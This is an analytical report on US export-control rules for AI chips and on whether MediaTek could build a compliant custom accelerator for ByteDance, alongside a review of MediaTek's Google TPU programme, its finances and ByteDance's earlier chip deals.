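|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Suppose MediaTek designs a chip that performs 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 250 × 8 = 2,000, and how US export rules treat it depends on the chip's physical size.

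| | 600 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Performance density | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Result | Listed in 3A090.b | Outside 3A090.a and .b |

The two chips do the same amount of arithmetic, but ByteDance could buy only the larger one without a licence under 3A090. The dividing line is a die area of 2,000 ÷ 3.2 = 625 square millimetres. The density limit is meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient dies, each with a modest TPP, into a powerful system.

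This example leaves little room for a more powerful chip. Its area of 800 square millimetres is close to the largest die that standard lithography machines can print. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip must have a density below 1.6 to avoid needing a licence, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres, or two very large dies in one package. Fast 4-bit arithmetic, which is popular for inference, can also push a chip over the limit. If the 800-square-millimetre chip could perform 700 trillion 4-bit operations per second, its TPP would be 2,800 and its density 3.5, so it would need a licence.

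The 600-square-millimetre chip might avoid a full licence under Notified Advanced Computing, a 2023 exception that lets sellers ship some .b chips to China if they notify BIS 25 days in advance and BIS doesn't object. But a customer would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing a chip that BIS could block 25 days before delivery.

### Data centers outside China

ByteDance can't avoid the licence requirement by putting the chips abroad. Since November 2023, the requirement has also covered companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Beijing. Chips for a data center it owned in Finland would therefore need the same licence as chips for one in China.

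Some exporters came to doubt this in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration, had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. It covers both paragraphs of 3A090 and the matching entries for computers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, as Howard Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

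Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in someone else's data center that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had taken the position since 2009 that giving a customer computing time over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now requires a licence for listed chips if the seller knows that a data center will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. Linked data centers count together, according to Morrison Foerster, so operators can't stay below the limit by splitting the work between buildings. Providers already offering such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

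According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies. This exemption would presumably cover the system that picks videos for TikTok users, but not the chatbot Doubao or the video generator Seedance. It applies only to rented computing, so ByteDance can't use it to buy listed chips for its own recommender systems.

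The change makes a chip below the 3A090 thresholds more valuable to ByteDance. Such chips don't count towards the 12 million TPP, and ByteDance could install them in its own data centers or rent them from others.

### The foundry's presumption

The 800-square-millimetre chip looks legal so far, but a foundry still has to manufacture it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) introduced a rule in January 2025 to give foundries clear tests for spotting suspicious orders. A few months earlier, chip analysts had found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI accelerator. The US government had long barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but TSMC had reportedly made the die for another Chinese company, Sophgo.

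Under the 2025 rule, foundries must presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, whatever its actual total processing performance (TPP). Until someone overcomes that presumption, the foundry must treat the chip as needing a licence for a Chinese customer.

A chip can avoid the rule's restrictions by having a low transistor count or a trusted designer. It qualifies on transistor count if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, confirms this. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without HBM. Foundries estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors their process can fit into a square millimetre.

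The 30-billion-transistor test conflicts with the density limit in 3A090. A 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so an 800-square-millimetre die counts as having 72 billion. To stay below 30 billion, the die would have to be smaller than about 333 square millimetres. But a chip of that size with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 4.8 and falls under 3A090.b, so its TPP must stay below 1,600. A large die on a 16-nanometre process could pass both tests, but it would use far more power. The transistor test is therefore little help for a large, modern inference chip.

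Foundries can accept a chip designer's word if BIS has approved the designer or if it counts as "authorized" for the time being. An authorized designer can't be located in China or have a Chinese parent, and it must give the foundry information about its customers, which the foundry reports to BIS, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists Taiwan among the places where an authorized designer may have its headquarters. Taiwan-based MediaTek is therefore eligible, while ByteDance is not.

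The temporary status won't last long enough for a ByteDance chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026, and a company counts as authorized for 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on the last day would lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless the bureau had approved it by then. The broker described earlier expects the ByteDance chip to tape out in 2028, so MediaTek would need full approval.

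In November 2026 BIS also narrowed the other ways of overcoming the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) describes a sharp cut to the fast track through approved packaging companies. The cut is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and the Korean industry fears it will hurt Samsung's foundry business.

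The result may depend on who counts as the designer. If MediaTek develops the whole accelerator, it can probably vouch for the chip. If ByteDance's engineers write the logic and MediaTek only turns it into a layout, a careful foundry would probably regard ByteDance as at least a co-designer; otherwise, any Chinese company could overcome the presumption by hiring a Taiwanese firm for the last stage. The foundry is therefore most likely to object if ByteDance supplies a nearly finished design, which the broker's schedule seems to require.

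### Memory

Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b limits the speed of an accelerator's memory. BIS controls HBM on its own in paragraph 3A090.c, added in December 2024, which covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package or stack. A stack of HBM3, which came into use in 2022, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 115 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, well above the limit.

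The control doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor, provided the package's main function is processing. SK Hynix could therefore deliver memory to a packaging plant in Taiwan, and MediaTek could ship the finished accelerator to China if the accelerator itself was below the thresholds. Packaging the chip in China would be much harder, because the loose memory stacks would need an export licence.

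An accelerator that complies with the published limits can still need an export licence because of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed its H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside 3A090, and gave it 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. BIS had made the change by letter, without amending the published thresholds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

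Such letters bind only the companies that receive them, and the legal case for sending one to MediaTek is weaker because the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers only listed chips. But in November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent a letter ordering Taiwan's TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. A custom chip would be especially vulnerable to a sudden restriction, since MediaTek couldn't easily sell the leftover stock to anyone else.

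### Each chip or the total?

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to each chip, so the number of identical chips ByteDance buys doesn't affect whether the entry covers them. In 杨's account of the Bloomberg story, the computing power ByteDance buys must stay below certain thresholds, which sounds like a limit on the whole order.

The broker forecasts a volume of one million chips a year. At a TPP of 2,000 each, they would total 2 billion TPP, which is equal to about 126,000 Nvidia H200s and is 167 times the total that BIS now allows a Chinese company to rent from one data center without a licence.

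US law does limit totals in some other situations. It caps rented computing, though that cap counts only listed chips. An October 2022 rule on supercomputers in China can apply even to chips outside 3A090. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few houses. Inference mostly uses 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a custom chip can leave out most of the circuits for 32-bit and 64-bit operations. If each chip performed 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second, ByteDance would have to fit 100,000 of them into that space to reach the limit.

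Bloomberg's claim is therefore right if "thresholds" means the power of each chip. Read as a limit on ByteDance's total purchases, it is wrong.

### Licences for stronger chips

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its licensing policy for selling stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Applications had faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would normally refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This TPP limit is more than ten times the example chip's TPP, so the policy might seem to make a weak design unnecessary.

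But the conditions fit an American product that already sells well at home. A custom chip for ByteDance would fail several of them:

- The policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from Taiwan remain under a presumption of denial.
- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the policy took effect on 15 January 2026. ByteDance's chip probably doesn't exist yet.
- Total shipments to China and Macau may be at most half of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. For a chip that only ByteDance buys, half of zero is zero.
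- The buyer has to use the chips in China or Macau. Applications for Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

The seller must also certify that the chips won't take foundry capacity away from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of every shipment. MediaTek could arrange the testing, but a new custom chip would have no history of US sales. A licence for a stronger ByteDance chip is legally possible, but no company could sensibly plan a project around getting one.

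### What a compliant chip gives up

A chip designed to stay outside 3A090 gives up most of the computing power a modern die could provide. The H200's TPP is almost eight times that of the 800-square-millimetre example, on a die of about the same size. Because a die of a given size costs about the same whatever its performance, ByteDance would pay for a large die and get the computing power of a much smaller one. For training, which needs enormous computing power, it would have to buy and connect several times as many chips.

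The limits affect inference less, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If each weight takes one byte, the earlier model with 100 gigabytes of weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce a word. The table compares the example chip, assuming its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, with an H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes per second and performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

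| | Compliant chip | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed for one user | 40 words per second | 48 words per second |
| Users who can share each pass at full speed | About 31 | About 206 |
| Top speed for all users together | 1,250 words per second | 9,900 words per second |

A single user would hardly notice the difference, but an operator with thousands of users would, because the H200 can serve many more of them each time it reads the model's weights. The common claim that limited chips are nearly as good for inference is therefore true of speed but not necessarily of cost.

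The gap in throughput is usually smaller in practice than in the table. A chatbot has to store data on each conversation in memory and read it for every new word, so memory slows the H200 down well before it reaches 206 users, especially in long conversations. But the compliant chip would be slow at processing a long question before the first word of the answer, because that stage is mostly arithmetic. ByteDance could use other accelerators for that stage and the custom chip only to generate the answers.

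MediaTek could also use its fast SerDes blocks to spread a large model over many compliant chips, because BIS dropped its original limit on links between chips from 3A090 in 2023. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reports that Qualcomm is preparing weaker accelerators for China too, which suggests that at least one other supplier expects customers to accept them.

### Could a $20,000 chip qualify?

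The law sets no price limit, but it is unclear whether a chip this weak could be worth $20,000, the low end of the broker's assumption. The H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM, reportedly sold for $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024. Chinese customers were therefore willing to pay a lot for a chip with fast memory but little computing power, at least when they couldn't get a better one.

More memory could raise the price further. Suppose the silicon and packaging cost $2,000 and HBM costs $30 per gigabyte (both figures are invented). A chip with 288 gigabytes would then cost $10,640 to make. At a gross margin of 43%, the rough estimate for MediaTek's current accelerators, it would sell for about $18,700. At the 22% margin from the earlier example with bought-in memory, it would sell for about $13,600.

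A compliant $20,000 chip is therefore possible, but most of its cost would be memory. ByteDance would pay about $10 for each unit of TPP, compared with roughly $2 for an H200 at $30,000. If the broker means a chip with much more computing power, MediaTek would need a licence that it is very unlikely to get. Without one, the sales behind the $20–25 billion revenue forecast would be illegal.

### Taiwan's own rules

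MediaTek also has to follow Taiwanese law, which requires permits for what Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities. Taiwan's list of these goods largely follows the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The government can also restrict exports to particular buyers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of restricted entities. News reports of that change did not name ByteDance among the additions.

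Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China requires approval for technical cooperation with mainland companies, and its national security law protects certain chip technologies as trade secrets. Selling finished chips would raise fewer questions under these laws than giving ByteDance circuit designs or a complete layout. A turnkey contract, under which MediaTek keeps most of its know-how, may therefore be easier to approve in both Taipei and Washington.

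### Should the United States allow such sales?

Supporters of these sales argue that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Money that ByteDance can't spend in Taiwan may go to Huawei or Cambricon, which can use it to improve their products. Signs of this shift have appeared since the November rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to local suppliers, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026), which cites Reuters.

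This argument would be much stronger if Chinese suppliers could deliver more chips to ByteDance, but Bloomberg reports that they already struggle to meet its demand. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, a MediaTek chip adds to China's computing power and takes few sales away from Huawei.

Supporters can also point out that a sale through MediaTek gives the US government more information than a purchase from Huawei, because the foundry has to report on chips from authorized designers. Much of ByteDance's computing also goes into recommending videos, which BIS doesn't regard as a comparable threat to national security. But an accelerator used to rank videos can also run a chatbot, and the US government would have little chance to check how the chips were being used once they were in a Chinese data center.

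The main objection is that limits on each chip do little to limit the total. Inference is also becoming part of training, since developers have models generate large numbers of answers and then train them on the best ones. A large stock of inference chips could help ByteDance improve its models as well as serve its users. In its November rule, BIS already refers to running advanced models as well as training them, and cites uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons development.

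Critics also object to giving a Chinese company access to factories that China can't match. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so a chip made by TSMC would use less power for the same work than one made in China. ByteDance would also compete with American customers for scarce wafers, packaging and HBM. BIS has accepted a version of this argument by requiring sellers of H200-class chips to certify that they won't divert foundry capacity from US customers.

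The restrictions have some effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the US rule "sets everyone back in China", and the next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company might lower its long-term target for data centers, The News International reports. Both were discussing access to computing in general, so their remarks don't show how much a ban on weak custom chips would add to that effect.

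The House and Senate have considered several bills on chip exports in the Congress that began in January 2025. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where controlled chips are, and the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual sales of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms sales, and the SAFE CHIPS Act would stop the Commerce Department from loosening its limits for 30 months. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

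These bills mainly concern chips that are more powerful than the 800-square-millimetre example. A greater risk for ByteDance is that BIS lowers the thresholds, adds a limit on memory bandwidth or narrows the foundry rule again. BIS can do any of these without a vote in Congress. It is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and The News International reports that Chinese companies that use TSMC or Samsung to make their chips could face tougher restrictions. A ByteDance chip that starts development in 2027 would have to comply with the rules in force when it ships, probably in 2029.

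## MediaTek's chip programme for Google

MediaTek has brought one AI accelerator to market, a version of Google's TPU. That programme is the best available evidence of whether MediaTek could deliver a chip for ByteDance. The first units shipped in September 2026, slightly earlier than planned. But nearly all of the programme's revenue is still forecast, and Google itself appears to design the most important part of the chip.

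### Who designs what

TrendForce's *MediaTek Forecasts $1B in ASIC Sales for 2026* (2026) identifies the programme as the TPU, but Tsai refuses to discuss the customer's chip architecture. Outsiders have to rely mostly on analysts' questions and the company's replies to work out who does what.

A large accelerator often contains several dies. Compute dies do the arithmetic, while an input/output (I/O) die moves data to and from other chips through SerDes links. On MediaTek's February 2026 call, a Citi analyst described the company's work as mainly SerDes and turnkey service (MediaTek, 2026). On the April call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether MediaTek could do more than the I/O die on the next chip, perhaps the compute die (MediaTek, 2026). Tsai neither confirmed nor corrected these descriptions, saying only that MediaTek was adding more value in both silicon and packaging.

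Google therefore most likely keeps the overall architecture and the compute circuits, while MediaTek supplies the fast links and probably the I/O die, and has the chip made and packaged. Google also writes the software and builds the finished chips into its own racks.

Broadcom has been Google's main partner since the first TPU, about a decade ago. It supplies SerDes and other circuit blocks, turns Google's logic into chip layouts and arranges manufacturing. On the April call, a JPMorgan analyst said that MediaTek's "bigger competitor", evidently Broadcom, had signed a five-year deal with the customer, and asked whether MediaTek might get one too. Ku replied that anyone could sign an agreement and that delivering the forecast revenue mattered more. MediaTek is the newer supplier, but *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek's TPU orders are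 large enough to challenge Broadcom's position.

MediaTek's work for Google shows that it can finish and deliver a chip whose core another company designed. This is limited evidence that it could deliver a chip for ByteDance, because the US foundry rule makes that division of work risky for ByteDance and favours a chip that MediaTek designs entirely itself. MediaTek has not yet delivered a data-center accelerator of that kind, although it has some relevant experience from designing complete phone chips, which include small AI processors.

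### From $1 billion to $16 billion

MediaTek has raised its forecasts several times within a year. Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025) reports the first of these forecasts, from the call on 31 October 2025. The July 2026 figures come from MediaTek's (2026) prepared remarks.

| Date of call | Revenue forecast for 2026 | Revenue forecast for 2027 | Market size and MediaTek's target share |
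|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $1 billion | Several billion | $50 billion in 2028; 10–15% |
| 4 February 2026 | More than $1 billion | Several billion | $50–70 billion in 2028; 10–15% |
| 30 April 2026 | About $2 billion | Several billion | $70–80 billion in 2027; 10–15% |
| 31 July 2026 | More than $2 billion | No figure | $80 billion in 2027; 15–20% |
| 30 October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion | About 20% in 2027 |

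The October forecast for 2027 matches the top of July's target range:

20% × $80 billion = $16 billion

The 20% share depends on MediaTek's own estimate of the market's size, so it is not separate evidence for the $16 billion. If the market were $100 billion, the same sales would be a 16% share.

A Morgan Stanley analyst suggested in February that Google's chips make up half or more of this market. If they were half of it in 2027, they would be worth $40 billion, and MediaTek would supply 40% of that. That would be a large share for a newcomer whose rival has a five-year deal.

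None of these figures represents completed sales. MediaTek did not disclose how much the accelerator earned in the third quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results*). Ku said in April that the company would consider reporting custom-chip revenue separately, probably from 2027. The first hard evidence should therefore come with the fourth-quarter results. MediaTek published the previous year's in early February.

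MediaTek's inventory rose 56% in three months to NT$153.5 billion, an increase of about NT$55 billion, which suggests that a large delivery was on its way. If the accelerators earn a gross margin of roughly 43%, as estimated earlier, those due for sale in the fourth quarter cost about NT$45 billion to make. Sean (2026) concludes in *Shipped Chips* that most of the first accelerators were still in stock at the end of September. That is plausible, but Blackwood points out that MediaTek didn't explain the increase, and some of it could be parts for phones, PCs or televisions.

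The fourth-quarter forecast looks fairly safe because it covers chips that MediaTek was already shipping when it made the forecast. The company has also been cautious with its recent short-term guidance. In July it expected third-quarter revenue of at most NT$159.8 billion, and actual revenue was NT$168.1 billion.

To meet the $16 billion forecast for 2027, MediaTek has to average $4 billion in sales a quarter, up from the $2.5 billion expected in late 2026. If sales rose by the same amount every quarter, they would have to reach $4.9 billion by the end of 2027. MediaTek said in April that it had secured capacity for "multiple billion" dollars of sales in 2027, but in October it was still looking for more. The main risk to the forecast is probably too little supply rather than weak demand from Google.

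### The next TPU and the EMIB rumours

MediaTek says its next chip for Google, due in volume in the first quarter of 2028, will deliver several times the performance per watt of the current one. Liu reports that before the October call, investors had heard rumours that this chip was late and that too many units were failing in Intel's EMIB packaging. Tsai and Ku answered that the chip was still on schedule.

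MediaTek's dates have moved a little. In February the company expected revenue to start in 2028. In April it planned to start mass production by the end of 2027, in July it promised high volume in 2028, and in October it specified the first quarter of 2028 for high volume. These statements can all be true if production starts slowly in December 2027 and speeds up over the next three months. At worst, the public dates show a slip of a few months since April, rather than a delay long enough to threaten the whole programme.

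IT之家's *联发科：第二款AI ASIC有望后年量产，英特尔EMIB进展良好* (2026), a Chinese report of the July call, gives a later timetable, with initial production starting only in 2028. But it also puts production of the current chip in the second quarter of 2026, whereas MediaTek clearly said the fourth, so its dates are poor evidence of a delay.

The next chip may not have reached tape-out yet. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, citing institutional investors, expects a first tape-out in January 2027 and shipments in the first quarter of 2028, according to EconoTimes. Finished chips usually arrive 11 to 19 months after tape-out, which would be between December 2027 and August 2028. The schedule is feasible, but a serious design error would probably cause MediaTek to miss it.

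Packaging yield matters because a failure at that stage wastes expensive parts that worked before assembly. If the dies, memory and substrate for one accelerator cost a hypothetical $8,000, the parts cost per working accelerator is $8,421 at a 95% yield and $10,000 at 80%. Low yield also means fewer accelerators from the same scarce supply of memory.

EMIB worries investors partly because most large AI accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS instead. In April, the Goldman Sachs analyst called MediaTek's choice one of investors' biggest concerns and asked about a backup plan. Tsai said that MediaTek was investing in two packaging technologies and had "no doubt" that both would reach high yields. In July, MediaTek named them as CoWoS and EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB with vertical connections through the silicon bridges. *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026) reports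 that the company described the yield as already very good.

MediaTek hasn't published a yield figure, so outsiders can't check this. If the January tape-out date is right, the yields so far must come from test packages, because the real chip doesn't exist yet. Engineers can use test packages to check whether the process works, but a very large chip with real memory stacks puts different stresses on the package as it heats up.

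In November MediaTek hired Navid Shahriari, a former Intel executive vice-president with 37 years in chips and packaging, as a senior vice-president, 三立新聞網 reports. The appointment is little help in judging whether the rumours were true, because a company might want someone with his experience either to fix a yield problem or to prepare to package millions of chips with Intel's technology. He should help MediaTek solve whatever problems appear.

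### Why falling phone sales matter

In 2025 MediaTek earned a record of about $10 billion from phone chips, more than half of its revenue. That business has since shrunk quickly. The revenue figures below, apart from the last, are calculated from percentages MediaTek published.

| Quarter | Phone-chip revenue | Share of MediaTek's revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | NT$89 billion | 59% | +8% |
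| First quarter of 2026 | NT$73 billion | 49% | −15% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | NT$62 billion | 41% | −20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | NT$62 billion | 37% | −17% |

The boom in AI data centers is a main cause of this fall. Data centers buy so much memory that phone makers have to pay more for it. Phone makers have raised their prices, and fewer people are buying phones. MediaTek expects worldwide phone shipments to drop by about 15% in 2026, which could be the sharpest decline on record, according to *MediaTek, Qualcomm shift focus to cloud AI as smartphones stall* (Liu, 2026).

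The accelerator could more than replace what MediaTek has lost. It is forecast to bring in $2.5 billion (about NT$79 billion) in the fourth quarter, more than all the company's phone chips earned in the third. It should also raise profit, because a few very large orders need less spending on sales and administration than hundreds of smaller products. At the midpoint of MediaTek's forecasts, operating profit would rise from 16.1% of revenue to about 19%.

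MediaTek would still be growing without Google. Its third-quarter revenue rose 18% from a year earlier, mainly because a division that sells chips for PCs, tablets, cars, televisions and networks grew by 63%. The fourth-quarter outlook without the accelerator is weaker. Blackwood calculates that the forecast leaves about NT$137 billion for everything else, compared with total third-quarter revenue of NT$168 billion, which included only about a month of initial accelerator shipments. MediaTek therefore either expects its other businesses to shrink or has again made a cautious forecast.

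### The money from Nvidia and Alphabet

Reports on MediaTek's finances in the autumn described a $3.5 billion investment by Nvidia and a $3.9 billion convertible bond whose buyers included Nvidia and Alphabet. The investment is almost certainly part of the bond. Sean, who cites the bond circular of 31 August, describes Nvidia's $3.5 billion as a bond that it can convert into shares. That would leave at most $400 million for Alphabet and any other buyers.

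Sean's article comes from a small analysis site, but MediaTek's accounts support it. If Nvidia had bought $3.5 billion of shares in addition to the bond, MediaTek would have raised $7.4 billion, or about NT$237 billion. Blackwood reports that financing brought in only NT$107.7 billion in the third quarter. That is closer to the value of the bond alone, about NT$125 billion, and dividends or repayments could explain the difference. Raising $7.4 billion would also have exceeded the $5 billion financing budget that MediaTek's board approved in July.

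A convertible bond is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares on agreed terms, so Nvidia is a creditor for now. If it converted at roughly MediaTek's mid-October market value of $210 billion, it would own a little under 2% of the company. Neither Nvidia's nor Alphabet's holding would be large enough to give it control over which customers MediaTek serves.

Nvidia has reasons to help finance MediaTek, even though MediaTek makes chips for Google, one of Nvidia's strongest competitors in accelerators. Nvidia and MediaTek also develop PC chips together, and MediaTek can connect its customers' accelerators to Nvidia's racks. Nvidia can earn something from a custom chip that uses its links, even if it loses the sale of its own accelerator.

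MediaTek needed the cash because its operations used NT$4.3 billion in the third quarter, after bringing in NT$24.3 billion in the second, even though its profit rose. Growing inventory probably accounts for most of the change. The $16 billion planned for 2027 would require even larger purchases.

### Room for another customer

A ByteDance project would start while MediaTek is busy with Google's chips. On the broker's schedule, joint development would begin in 2027, while MediaTek is rapidly increasing production of the current TPU and testing the next one. Tape-out would follow in 2028, when the next TPU enters volume production. If the unnamed second customer is a company other than ByteDance, MediaTek will also be working on that customer's chip.

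MediaTek has moved many engineers to data-center work and is hiring more, including specialists in system architecture, power and optics. Ku said in April that investment in the area had "almost doubled". Total research spending reached NT$42.2 billion in the third quarter, up 16% from a year earlier, according to TelecomLead. DIGITIMES's *聯發科內部資源重心轉移 「ASIC事業群」漸成決策核心* (2026) reports that the custom-chip unit is gaining influence within the company.

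MediaTek can reuse some of its work for Google, such as a SerDes block or a packaging method, for other customers, but not Google's own circuits. Tsai said in February that the company was developing technology that was "not just for one customer". MediaTek's scarcest staff are likely to be those who have already taken a large accelerator through layout, packaging and testing, because the company has completed only one such project.

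Wafers from TSMC's newest processes will also be scarce. On the April call, a Bank of America analyst noted that weak phone sales freed some of MediaTek's wafers in 2026 but that 2027 would be tighter, and asked who would come first if TSMC delivered only 80% of what MediaTek wanted. Ku wouldn't say, but Tsai had said in February that, as a general rule, MediaTek would allocate supply among its products according to overall profitability.

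ByteDance might avoid this competition. A chip weak enough to meet the US limits doesn't need a 2- or 3-nanometre process, so MediaTek could use an older one with more spare capacity, though the chip would use more power. A standard wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres. If three-quarters of them worked, a million chips a year would take about 21,000 wafers, or 1,700 a month, which is a small order for TSMC.

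Memory is a harder problem. A chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes, and one with 288 gigabytes needs 12. A million chips a year would need 4 million to 12 million stacks from the same three makers that supply Nvidia and Google. MediaTek told investors in July that it coordinates memory and substrates for its customers, so it has experience with these suppliers. But that doesn't increase the supply, and ByteDance might have to reserve its own memory.

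Having two packaging routes should make it easier for MediaTek to take on another project. If the next TPU uses EMIB, as investors assume, more of MediaTek's CoWoS capacity could go to other customers when production of the current TPU declines. But if EMIB yields are lower than expected, Google may want that capacity back, and a newer customer might have to wait.

The programme has also made MediaTek dependent on one buyer. If its other businesses stayed at the level implied for the fourth quarter, they would bring in about $17 billion in 2027, so Google's $16 billion would be almost half of total revenue. In February Tsai had thought AI chips might reach 20%. Google could shift orders back to Broadcom. It could also finish more of the design itself and buy directly from the foundry, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling. When analysts raised this possibility, Tsai said the choice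 was not really up to MediaTek, but argued that customers still need partners while the market grows so fast.

That dependence gives MediaTek a good reason to want ByteDance as a customer, and perhaps to accept a lower margin. It also gives MediaTek a reason to serve Google first in a shortage, since a disappointed Google could do far more damage to its sales than ByteDance could. ByteDance would be wise to ask for reserved capacity in the contract, and MediaTek would probably want a large advance payment in return.

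## ByteDance's chip projects with Broadcom, Samsung and Qualcomm

MediaTek is at least the fourth chip company ByteDance has reportedly talked to about custom data-center chips since 2024, after Broadcom, Samsung and Qualcomm. The reports about those three give volumes and dates, and some of the dates have now passed, so they help in judging how reliable stories about advanced talks are. Almost all the information comes from unnamed people. The only custom chips ByteDance reportedly has in use became known through passing mentions in stories about their successors.

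### Broadcom's 5-nanometre chip

In June 2024 Reuters and Bloomberg reported on an AI processor that Broadcom might design for ByteDance and TSMC would manufacture. The Bloomberg story, *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (Huang, 2024), cites one person familiar with the discussions, who said ByteDance and Broadcom had talked about a custom 5-nanometre chip but had not reached a deal. Reuters, by contrast, had reported that the design was well under way and that the chip would comply with US export limits.

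Both accounts could be right, because companies sometimes start designing a chip under a preliminary agreement, before signing a production contract. Neither account included a price or a number of chips. ByteDance, Broadcom and TSMC did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

Huang's source also said that Broadcom already supplied an older, 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. This claim is stronger than the headline's because it concerns a finished chip, but it comes from the same single source.

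In March 2024, Broadcom told investors that it had added a new customer for AI accelerators and would start shipping to it within a few months. The customer may have been ByteDance, but Broadcom didn't name it. If it was ByteDance, the shipments must have been the 7-nanometre processor, because the 5-nanometre design had not reached tape-out by June.

The fate of the 5-nanometre chip is not publicly known. Reuters did not expect TSMC to start making it in 2024. If the design had gone to TSMC in January 2025, finished chips would normally have arrived in volume between December 2025 and August 2026. The lack of an announcement is poor evidence that the companies gave up, because as of June 2026 ByteDance had never publicly disclosed any progress with its in-house chips, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026).

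US policy may have hindered the project. Washington's letter to TSMC in November 2024 and the foundry rule of January 2025 both came before the chip could have entered production. But the new restrictions need not have ended the project, because Broadcom is an American company and could have vouched for a chip it had designed.

### Samsung and SeedChip

In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing its own inference chip, codenamed SeedChip, and was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing it. Samsung would have been the chip's foundry, a quite different role from Broadcom's.

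According to The American Bazaar's account of the Reuters story, two people described the talks and said ByteDance wanted samples by the end of March. One of them and a third person gave the target of at least 100,000 chips in 2026. Only one source said the negotiations included access to memory. TechNode adds that ByteDance might raise output to as many as 350,000 chips over time.

Memory is a good reason to choose Samsung, which makes HBM as well as processors for other companies, whereas TSMC makes no memory. If each SeedChip hypothetically used four HBM stacks, 100,000 chips would need 400,000 stacks and 350,000 chips would need 1.4 million. ByteDance could have tried to secure the stacks and the foundry capacity in one negotiation.

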